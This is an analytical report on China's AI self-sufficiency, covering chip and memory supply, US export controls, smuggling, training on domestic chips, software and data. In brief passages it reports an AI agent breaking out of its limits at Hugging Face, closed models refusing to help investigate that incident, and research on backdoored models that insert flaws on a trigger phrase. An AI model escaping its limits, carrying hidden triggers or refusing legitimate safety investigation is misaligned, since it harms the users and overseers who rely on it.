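| Chinese HBM, counting all chips | 16% | 14% |
| No foreign machines at any stage | Probably 0% | Probably 0% |

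For a sudden cut-off, 57% is probably the most useful figure. If China lost all foreign memory but its factories' foreign machines kept running, Huawei could still make about 990,000 Ascend chips a year, equivalent to 500,000 H100s. Three quarters of the Ascend chips would have the slower memory. That output is more than many people in Washington would have predicted in 2022, but it would last only as long as SMIC and CXMT could get spare parts and chemicals.

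Comparing Huawei with Nvidia helps show whether China can match American laboratories, but not whether it can meet the needs of other users. Chips with Chinese HBM come to about 0.5% of Nvidia's output, which is far too little to match those laboratories. A hospital or a car factory only needs enough computing power to run its models.

### The outlook for 2028 and 2030

If Huawei has only Chinese HBM in 2028, Epoch AI expects it to make just under 1 million H100-equivalents that year, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch assumes that CXMT's HBM production reaches 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028 and that Huawei gets 65% of the resulting memory. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller Chinese company, adds a tenth as much and that Nvidia takes 44% of the world's HBM.

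Huawei's output of AI chips with Chinese HBM is projected to grow eightfold in two years, from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to almost 1 million in 2028. Its total output in 2026 is already 880,000 H100-equivalents, but that includes chips with foreign HBM or no HBM, which the 2028 projection leaves out. Huawei could also keep making chips with slower memory. Another 750,000 chips like the 950PR would raise its output from 1% to about 1.4% of Nvidia's.

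Epoch AI splits the gap with Nvidia into two factors, which multiply together:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Combined advantage | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) eases, but by then Nvidia's chips are even further ahead, so more HBM alone won't let Huawei catch up. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

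The gap is smaller for memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can fetch data. Huawei reaches 3.2% of Nvidia's output on that measure in 2028. Bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model generates answers.

In Epoch AI's rough and deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese factories begin processing 2 million memory wafers a month, well above some analysts' estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei then makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. The calculation relies on the Ascend 980, a chip whose specifications Huawei hasn't published, so the range could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Both projections also assume that HBM remains the tightest constraint. If SMIC runs short of capacity first, Huawei will make less.

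### The case for large linked systems

Huawei argues, in response to the comparison with Nvidia, that customers don't use chips one at a time. Nvidia joins 72 chips in a rack with its fastest network. Huawei already joins 384 and plans to ship a system with 8,192 in the last quarter of 2026. On paper, that system can match about 17 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra racks in low-precision calculations per second.

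Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, thinks the effective gap is narrowing because "system-level competitiveness matters more than ever," according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

The approach is better suited to mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many specialised parts and pass each word through only a few of them. Huawei can spread the parts over thousands of chips, so that no single chip has to hold or do very much. The chips then exchange many very short messages, which doesn't require especially high-bandwidth connections.

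For other work, the distance between chips becomes a problem. In an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at once. Huawei's 8,192-chip system can't do this, so data travelling between distant chips goes through shared links that may become congested. How much this slows a model down depends on how well software keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei hasn't published the network measurements needed to work out the slowdown.

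Linking chips together also doesn't increase their supply. The 320,000 HBM-equipped 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate would fill 39 of the large systems. DeepSeek alone plans to put at least 160,000 of them, half the year's estimated supply, in a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

### Later news

In September 2026, Huawei said its next chips would launch in the first and third quarters of 2027. That looks earlier than the schedule in Epoch AI's report, which had systems based on the Ascend 960 arriving in the fourth quarter. But an earlier launch would add little computing power if the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits production. On the roadmap Huawei published in 2025, the 960 has twice the computing power of the 950DT but also twice the memory, so the same memory supply would make half as many chips, with the same total computing power.

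Prices are better evidence. The Straits Times reports that Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were in short supply. We would expect this if Epoch AI is right about HBM.

CXMT's third-quarter results are harder to interpret because, in a worldwide memory shortage, a company can earn much more from ordinary memory without making any more HBM. Only a separate figure for HBM shipments would test the forecast.

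Huawei also claims to lead Nvidia inside China. It shipped fewer chips than Nvidia in the first half of 2026, 572,000 to 678,000, but may have overtaken it since. To meet the estimate of 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, over 60% more than in the first. That's plausible, since the 950DT was only due to enter mass production in the second half, but it leaves little room for delays.

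### American controls from 2022 to 2026

Chinese companies get much of their computing power from foreign chips, and how they get it depends on what American law allows at the time.

| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department requires licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, and presumes it will refuse them |
| October 2023 | It tightens the rules and extends them to more chips |
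| December 2024 | It adds HBM |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system; the Trump administration announces in May that it won't enforce it |
| April 2025 | The Commerce Department requires licences for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules |
| July 2025 | It lets H20 sales resume |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with 25% of the revenue going to the government |
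| January 2026 | The Commerce Department starts to review applications for such chips case by case |
| November 2026 | It restricts the renting of chips in other countries' data centres |

Until late 2025, most of these measures closed a loophole that companies had found in the previous one. The H200 decision loosened the restrictions instead. Under the January 2026 policy, sellers had to show that exports wouldn't leave American customers short and that the Chinese buyers screened their own customers. An independent American laboratory also had to test the chips.

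The November rule again closes gaps in the controls, by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips when the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which works out at about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also makes it harder for foundries to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls, which should make another purchase like Sophgo's more difficult.

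Critics see a large gap in the rule. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a repost of a *Fortune* commentary, points out that officials can license shipments of the hardware but not its rental. A bill to change this passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 in January and was still waiting in the Senate in early December. Even so, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled because of the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

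### Licensed chips

News reports often cite a figure of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for China, which comes from licensing records that Brian Mast, a Republican congressman, made public in November. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) puts the requests at 3.4 million chips and the approvals at more than 879,000.

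The approved chips included Nvidia's H200s and at least 300,000 chips from its competitor AMD, for ByteDance, Tencent, DiDi and Kuaishou, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Most of the approved chips probably never arrived. The same article reports that the records, dated 11 May, mark the sales as "Approved, not shipped". Erich Grunewald, who researches chip smuggling, estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by early November.

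Most of the 678,000 chips that Nvidia reportedly shipped to China in the first half of the year must have been weaker models or chips that came in without a licence.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

Its researchers made two estimates. For the first, they added up the chips reported missing in criminal indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false accusations and undetected smuggling. They assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a figure based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the second, they estimated how many dealers were selling restricted chips inside China and how many chips each one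 sold. The first method gave about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

This agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because both methods draw on some of the same press reports. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the largest American smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That amount through a single route is consistent with an overall total of several hundred thousand.

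### Rented chips

Alibaba and ByteDance have also trained models on rented chips in data centres across South-East Asia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented foreign chips provide a quarter of China's AI computing power, according to ChinaTechNews. The Russian site ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and a projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The projection dates from October, before the new rule, and now looks too high.

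### Adding it up without counting twice

Epoch AI says that smuggled chips made up about a third of the computing power physically in China, and the Institute for Progress says that rented chips make up a quarter of the computing power Chinese companies use at home and abroad. These are shares of different totals, so they can't be added to get 58%. If the rented quarter is abroad, the other three quarters is in China, and a third of that is another quarter of the total. Smuggled and rented chips together would then make up about half of what Chinese companies use, which agrees with Grunewald's "almost half". This is approximate because the figures are for slightly different dates.

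The absolute numbers don't add up neatly either:

| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 879,000 chips | Permission to sell Nvidia and AMD chips | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| 40,000 chips | H200s that reached mainland China under licence | December 2025 to early November 2026 |
| 660,000 H100-equivalents | Smuggled chips in China | All years up to the end of 2025 |
| About 1 million H100-equivalents | Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | 2026 |
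| 880,000 H100-equivalents | Huawei's production | 2026 only |

Some chips may also be counted as both smuggled and rented. When Nvidia inspected the data centres of Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the November scandal, it couldn't find about 50,000 of the company's chips. Epoch AI includes them in its list of alleged smuggling as 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of the total. Nvidia later said that it had found "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. If Alibaba was using the missing chips in Malaysia all along, they should be counted only as rented.

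Some chips that count as Chinese contain foreign memory. More than a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that the company stockpiled or smuggled.

### Beijing's choice

If all 879,000 approved chips had been H200s and had arrived, they would have matched Huawei's entire output for 2026. (An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, but has more memory.) Beijing is at least partly responsible for the shortfall. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s by early March 2026, then reportedly stopped production while it waited for China to approve imports. Later that month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the approvals had come through and production would restart. Nvidia has since said it stopped shipping H200s to China.

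The case for letting Nvidia's chips into China is that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still train their models largely on them and are short of computing power, and Huawei can't meet the demand.

The main argument for Beijing to keep out imported AI chips, that they take customers from Chinese chipmakers, is fairly weak in 2026. Huawei can sell every 950DT it makes, even after a 60% price rise, so imported Nvidia H200s would mostly add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. Blocking them also wouldn't help Huawei make more chips, because its output is limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

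The argument is stronger for 2028. CXMT and SMIC are spending heavily on factories that will take years to fill, and they need some confidence that they will still have buyers. Chinese laboratories also have little reason to adapt their software to Ascend chips if they can get Nvidia's. And Washington could stop the sales again, as it did with the H20 after Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion worth.

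Beijing discourages or delays large legal chip imports, but selling smuggled chips isn't illegal inside China, and the Ministry of State Security has made getting around US export controls a national priority, according to ChinaTechNews. Chinese companies also freely rent chips abroad. This gives the best laboratories access to Nvidia's chips while leaving much of the open market at home to Huawei. It may be a deliberate strategy, or it may result from an industry ministry, an intelligence service and several companies each pursuing their own aims.

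China depends on chips in other countries' data centres, and the November rule now threatens its access to them. If Chinese companies lost all their rented computing power, replacing it would take more than a year of Huawei's entire chip production.

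## Self-sufficiency in models, software and data

A country with enough chips still needs engineers who can design a model, software that makes the chips work together, and data for the model to learn from. China is closer to self-sufficiency in these than in chips. But its companies' claims are easy to misread, because "domestic" can mean that a model was designed by Chinese engineers, that it was trained on Chinese chips, or only that it can run on them.

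### Designed, trained or run in China

Designing a model means choosing its structure, writing the training code and preparing the data. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and several other Chinese companies can clearly do all of this. But most of them have preferred to train their models on Nvidia's chips, and they seem to have used them for their newest models too.

Published model weights can contain evidence of which chips a developer used. Before training, a chip fills the model with random-looking numbers, which training changes but does not completely erase. The chip calculates these numbers from a starting value, called a seed, and arranges them in a way that depends on how many processor cores it has. For Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, the researcher Will DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed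 and layout for ones that fitted the published weights. DeepSeek's V4 models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and MiniMax's M3 all matched Blackwell, a generation of Nvidia chips that require an American licence for export to China. Chance alone should have produced a best match of about 8 standard deviations, but these models' matches were all 49 or more. The method's results also matched the developers' own statements in all 24 cases where they had already named their hardware.

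The method identifies only the chip that created the starting numbers, and a company could have switched to another chip for the training. It also can't show where the chips were. In July 2026 a White House official said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). DePue's result supports the official's claim about which chips Moonshot used, but it doesn't show whether Moonshot broke the law, since Chinese companies could still rent such chips abroad at the time.

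DeepSeek has tried to train on Chinese chips. After it released R1 in January 2025, regulators encouraged it to switch to Huawei's Ascend chips for its next model, R2. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team never completed a successful training run and went back to Nvidia, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek kept the Ascend chips for running models. It reportedly plans to train its V5 model on the Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces this story to a single Chinese newspaper, so the plan is less well established than the number of headlines suggests.

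Other companies have succeeded. In June 2026 Meituan, best known for food delivery, released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The company said it had trained the model from scratch on 50,000 Chinese chips but didn't name the chipmaker, according to Reuters' *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. DePue, who has no stake in Meituan's claim, supported it by finding no trace of Nvidia in the weights.

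China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, trained the 285-billion-parameter Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and released it in November. ITHome's *中国电信发布星辰大模型 Xing4.1-Preview，基于国产芯片、框架完成训练* (2026) repeats the company's description of the model as "independent and controllable" at every level. That description goes too far, because many 910C chips contain processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. China Telecom therefore probably couldn't buy the same cluster again if foreign supplies stopped.

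Running a model on Chinese chips is the easiest of the three claims to meet. Chen (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* that more than ten Chinese chipmakers supported SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B on 17 November, the day it was released. The model has only about nine billion parameters, so it fits on a single chip. A better test is Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash, which processed 62 trillion tokens on 100,000 Chinese chips during a trial. The trial involved running a finished model, although Chen presents it as an example of training on Chinese chips.

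| Model | Chips that trained it | Chips that run it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Probably Nvidia Blackwell | Includes chips at American cloud companies |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Probably Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia and Huawei |
| LongCat-2.0 | 50,000 Chinese chips of unknown make | Nvidia and Chinese |
| Xing4.1-Preview | 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910Cs | Huawei |
| SenseNova Loop-9B | Not part of the claim | More than ten Chinese makes |

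*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of DeepSeek's V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips, including training on text about operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. If DePue is right, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was first trained on Nvidia chips and then trained further on Huawei's.

### What training on Chinese chips costs

Training is harder than running a model because all the chips have to work on the same copy. A company that only runs a model can put copies on small groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others carry on. In training, thousands of chips exchange results after every step and wait for the slowest. China Telecom's *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that stopping background programs from interrupting the ordinary processors that feed work to the Ascend chips made training 1–2% faster on 512 chips but 5–10% faster on 8,192. The gain was greater on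 the larger cluster because it nearly always has a chip running late.

Meituan has published enough to allow a rough estimate of efficiency. A common rule puts the calculations needed for training at

6 × active parameters × training tokens

where active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. According to the model card for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the model has about 48 billion active parameters and learned from more than 35 trillion tokens, which makes about 10²⁵ calculations. The card gives the chip time as "millions of accelerator-days". If that means at least two million, the training took at least 40 days on 50,000 chips.

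DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 111,000 chip-days on Nvidia's H800. Meituan did about three times as many calculations but used at least 18 times the chip time, so each of its chips did at most about a sixth as much work a day as an H800. DeepSeek also saved time by using less precise arithmetic, and Meituan's chips may be weaker than Huawei's best. A company with plenty of chips can tolerate this lower output, but Chinese companies do not have plenty of chips.

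China Telecom reports most of its progress as percentages of its own earlier speed, but absolute speeds can be calculated from some of its tests. In the fastest one, 1,024 Ascend processors took 24.5 seconds to train on 4.2 million tokens. If speed rose in proportion to the number of processors, 8,192 of them would train on 10 trillion tokens in about 85 days. These tests used very long documents, which are slow to process, so ordinary training is probably faster.

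Outsiders cannot work out how much money was spent or how many attempts failed. Meituan says that it never had to go back to an earlier saved version, which is impressive for a run of that size, but the statement covers only the run that produced the model. QbitAI's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) notes that companies training on Chinese chips had usually disclosed little beyond the fact that the training worked. China Telecom's 32-page report is a real improvement, but a company that gives up on Chinese chips has no reason to publish one, and DeepSeek's failure became known only because people talked to a newspaper.

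### How software ties users to a chip

Engineers usually write AI models in a framework such as PyTorch, which Meta created, rather than writing instructions for the chip directly. The framework breaks the model down into operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and runs a small program called a kernel for each. A kernel has to suit the chip closely, down to how much data fits in the memory next to each core. Since Nvidia launched CUDA, its system for writing and running kernels, almost twenty years ago, the company and thousands of outside engineers have built a large stock of fast, well-tested kernels.

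Developers who move to Huawei chips have to replace their CUDA software. Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is CANN, which dates from 2018, and its framework is MindSpore. A missing kernel stops the model from running, a slow one wastes an expensive chip, and one that rounds numbers slightly differently can spoil weeks of training without anyone noticing. In *国芯训国模，真交卷了*, Yun Peng (2026) lists what a company has to rework when it leaves CUDA: the operations, the communication between chips, the stability of large clusters and even the structure of the model.

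China Telecom changed its model to suit Huawei's 910C chip, which is good at multiplying large tables of numbers but slower at simpler arithmetic and at fetching data from memory. The engineers gave the model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, so that it would spend more of its time on large multiplications. Training became about 10% faster. They also dropped a common method that splits a model's layers into stages on different groups of chips, because with four stages and eight batches of work the chips would be idle about 27% of the time. These choices make sense, but each makes it a little less attractive to move the model to another company's chips later, so a customer that stops relying on Nvidia may come to depend on Huawei.

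Epoch AI thinks Huawei's CANN software is still years behind Nvidia's CUDA but could catch up the same way CUDA got ahead. Leading laboratories pushed Nvidia's chips to their limits and found weak points, which Nvidia fixed in the next version. DeepSeek has started doing this for Huawei, and on 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of several of its core programs. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe the relationship as a trade in which DeepSeek gets computing power and Huawei gets a leading laboratory to prove its chips. They consider Huawei's software already "mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027.

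The two assessments can be partly reconciled. DeepSeek has some of the best kernel engineers in the world, who can write what CANN lacks, but an ordinary company needs software that works without them. Shan and Patel also base much of their case on tests of the chip and on running DeepSeek's models. The more important test for DeepSeek will be whether it can complete a full training run like the one that failed in 2025.

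A common software layer would reduce dependence on any one chipmaker. FlagOS, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, lets developers write a model once and run it on 35 chips from 21 manufacturers, according to Jeong (2026), in *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속*. Running ten models on all 35 chips then takes about 45 adaptations, one for each model and one for each chip, instead of 350. The general code is usually slower than code written for a single chip, because it can rarely use that chip's particular features as well. FlagOS's kernels also use Triton, a programming language that the American company OpenAI developed and gave away. This dependence on American technology is weak, because anyone can keep a copy of Triton and change it.

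Software can't make up for missing hardware. Jeong reports that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, called the shortage of computing power the biggest constraint on his company's M4 model, which he rated 50 out of 100.

### American companies and Chinese models

American companies also depend on China, because many of them use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes tools for programmers, acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, American hosting companies such as Together AI, Fireworks AI and DigitalOcean quickly offered it to their customers, according to Zimubang's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026).

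One obvious reason is price, which Zimubang gives as $0.87 per million output tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But companies also want models that they can inspect, modify and run on their own computers. After an AI agent broke out of its limits at Hugging Face, staff there found that some closed models refused to help investigate on safety grounds. They instead ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions.

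By then, according to Chow, Washington faced three hard questions about AI, one of which was whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic had warned policymakers that Chinese companies could copy American models through distillation and release the results publicly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on 22 July that American companies should be free to use good Chinese models. Two days later, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter against restricting open-weight models too early. OpenAI and Google signed it that weekend, although OpenAI continued to warn about distillation.

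Anthropic had not signed by 27 July. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never called for a complete ban and that ordinary open models were valuable to the public. But he said that safeguards were hard to keep on the most powerful models once their weights were public, and that all strong models should undergo safety tests.

Zimubang points out that everyone in the dispute was also defending a business. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, while Nvidia and Microsoft sell the chips and data centres that people need to run open ones. These interests don't make either side wrong, since Amodei's point about safeguards and the Hugging Face example against him would both hold even if Anthropic sold nothing.

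The American government has so far restricted the use of Chinese AI more in its own agencies than in private companies. According to China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), it left Chinese open-weight models out of its voluntary testing scheme in August, so American companies could keep using and adapting them without a government check. In October it told civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI.

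American companies can also use domestic models. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model it is promoting as an American alternative to Chinese ones.

### Is a downloaded model a dependence?

Users of a downloaded model are mostly independent of its developer, since they keep their copies whatever happens to the developer. A company that rents an American model over the internet is more exposed, as Anthropic's customers found in June when Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

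A copy of an open model is only useful to someone who can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even at half a byte each they take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of five of Nvidia's B300 chips. Processing text requires more memory on top of that. Most small companies will therefore pay a hosting company to run the model. But if several hosts offer the same model, the customer can switch between them, which nobody can do with a closed model.

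American users of Kimi or Qwen depend on Moonshot or Alibaba for the next version, and either company could stop publishing weights if its investors want more revenue or if Beijing's proposed export controls require a licence. Cursor's case suggests that the loss would be manageable. Cursor said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the original Kimi model and the rest into its own training. If it switched to another open model, Cursor would have to repeat that training but would keep its data and methods.

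Trust is a separate problem from supply. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a developer can train a model to write safe code in ordinary use but insert flaws when a particular phrase appears, and that standard safety training didn't remove this behavior. No one has shown that a Chinese company has done this with a published model, but reading the weights can't rule it out, so a bank or a power company has reason to be careful about using one.

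### What models learn from

A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, mostly web pages but also computer code, books and scientific papers. Developers remove duplicates and low-quality text, and give more weight to useful sources. They then train the model on a much smaller set of examples that show it how to answer questions, solve problems and use tools.

Much of the web text comes from Common Crawl, an American non-profit organisation that copies billions of pages and lets anyone download them. About 5% of its pages are in Chinese, compared with more than 40% in English, although about a fifth of the world's internet users live in China. Much of what Chinese people write is inside apps such as WeChat, where outside crawlers can't collect it. The open Chinese web is also shrinking, from 5.3 million websites in 2017 to 3.9 million in 2023, according to official figures.

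This matters less than it might seem. Chinese companies can collect their own Chinese text, and DeepSeek trained its V2 model on slightly more Chinese than English. Models also apply much of what they learn in one language to others, and mathematics and code are largely the same everywhere. But Chinese developers still rely heavily on text that foreigners wrote.

It would be very hard to cut Chinese companies off from training text. At about four bytes a token, 35 trillion tokens take up 140 terabytes, which fits on five large hard drives. An embargo could affect only new material. Publishers and sites such as Reddit already charge American AI companies for access to some of it, and they could refuse to sell to Chinese ones.

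Chinese rules narrow the supply of data further. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers must check each source before collecting from it and exclude it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, a category that in China includes much political writing. They must also balance foreign sources with Chinese ones.

### State data and labelling

The Chinese government has treated data as an economic resource, alongside land and labour, since 2020. In 2023 it set up the National Data Administration to get ministries, hospitals and companies to share more data. By mid-2025 the agency had counted more than 35,000 "high-quality" datasets totalling over 400 petabytes. That is nearly 3,000 times the size of the text in LongCat-2.0's training data, so most of it must be images, video and measurements. It could be very useful for robots or medical diagnosis, but its size alone is little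 indication of its quality.

Raw data often needs labels. Workers mark the tumour in a scan or the pedestrian in a photograph, or choose the better of two answers from a model. China's government has chosen seven cities as centres for this work and wants the labelling industry to grow by more than 20% a year until 2027. This may be the wrong kind of labour for the most advanced models, because training them increasingly requires lawyers, programmers and mathematicians to write difficult problems, though China also has many people in these professions.

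The US government has large data collections of its own. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to bring federal scientific data together for training AI, under a programme called the Genesis Mission.

Both countries restrict the movement of data across their borders. A company in China needs official approval to send abroad "important data" or the personal details of more than a million people. Since April 2025, American rules have barred or limited sales of bulk personal data to China, with thresholds as low as 100 people for genetic data. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in January 2025 that China wouldn't let the company take driving videos out of the country, and that the United States wouldn't let it train its AI in China. Tesla's engineers instead used videos of Chinese streets that they found on the internet.

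These rules matter most for data that isn't public, such as hospital records and readings from factory machines. China has more factories than any other country, so it may well have an advantage in factory data.

### Data that machines make

Developers now produce much of their own training data. They have a model rewrite a textbook in several styles, or have it solve thousands of mathematics problems and keep the solutions with the right answer. China Telecom had AI agents invent programming tasks and other agents attempt them, then used automatic tests to check whether the new code worked and whether it had broken the old code.

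Training on model-generated text works because developers check the text first. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of a model learns only from the unfiltered output of the previous one, rare facts disappear and the text eventually turns to nonsense. Later researchers found that the damage is much smaller if developers keep the original human text and add the model output to it.

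Using synthetic data makes a country less dependent on foreign text but more dependent on chips, because generating each example takes computing power and most attempts at hard problems are discarded. This is a bad trade-off for China, which can get text easily but is short of chips.

### How distillation works

A model can also learn from a better one. In the classic form of distillation, the teacher gives the student its probability for every possible next word. If pᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i and qᵢ is the student's, training reduces

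loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

If the teacher gives three words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%, the loss is 0.99. The loss falls to its minimum of 0.80 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. The student learns more from the teacher's probabilities than from ordinary text because they show how plausible the other words were as well as which word came next.

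The owner of a closed model doesn't reveal these probabilities, so outsiders have to use the model's written answers. They send the model many thousands of questions, discard the bad answers and train their own model on the rest. Training on answers works well. When DeepSeek trained an Alibaba model on about 800,000 of R1's answers, the model solved 73% of the problems on a difficult American mathematics exam. The same Alibaba model solved 47% when it learned by trial and error instead.

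DeepSeek used its own model as the teacher, as companies often do to make small, cheap versions of their products. American companies object when a competitor distils their models without permission, which their terms of service forbid.

### The American accusations

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with them. It attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

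If Moonshot's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they totalled about seven billion tokens, or 0.02% of the text that Meituan used for LongCat-2.0. That is too little to build a leading model on its own. But there were more than four times as many exchanges as examples used to transform the Alibaba model, so they could have made a real difference to the last stages of training.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's strongest public model, Claude Fable 5, to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). AFP's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026) described the alleged copying as covert. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) reported that several researchers said there was no evidence for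 the accusation, and that some pointed to technical innovations in K3 that Moonshot couldn't have copied from a chatbot's responses.

Moonshot had roughly three weeks to collect Fable 5's answers before it announced K3. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, and Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for about two weeks in between. DePue estimates that K3's main training run took two to three months, so most of it must have happened before Fable 5 came out. Moonshot could still have used the answers in the finishing stages of training, where they would have been most useful.

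Anthropic's account of the 16 million exchanges is fairly strong evidence that someone collected answers on a large scale, because a company can see its own traffic. Outsiders would find it harder to check who was behind the accounts. The case against K3 is weaker without similar records. Even output that identifies a model as Claude proves little, since the model may have learned it from the many chatbot conversations copied onto the web. Anthropic could make a better case by planting rare, harmless patterns in its answers to suspicious accounts and looking for them in K3, whose weights anyone can test.

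China Daily's editorial replied to Washington in August. It complained that American politicians no longer need evidence for allegations against China, and that the US government lets American companies "use, fine-tune and distill" Chinese open models. The comparison is only partly fair, because Zhipu and Meituan release their models under a licence that allows almost any use, so an American company that distils them has the owner's permission. But the editorial is right that American companies gain from Chinese work and would lose something if the two industries separated completely.

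Whether distillation counts as "theft" is also disputed. Customers who distill a model pay for its answers, and under American law text that a machine wrote by itself probably has no copyright. AI companies have themselves been accused of taking other people's work, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

### What self-sufficiency in data could mean

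A claim of self-sufficiency in chips has to state a level, a quantity and a length of time. The same test works for data if one separates the data a country already has from the new data it needs.

China would easily be self-sufficient using the data it already holds. If all foreign data stopped today, Chinese developers would still have their copies of the public web and could retrain a model like Kimi K3 as often as their chip supply allowed. The United States is in the same position, though its developers' data covers Chinese sources less well.

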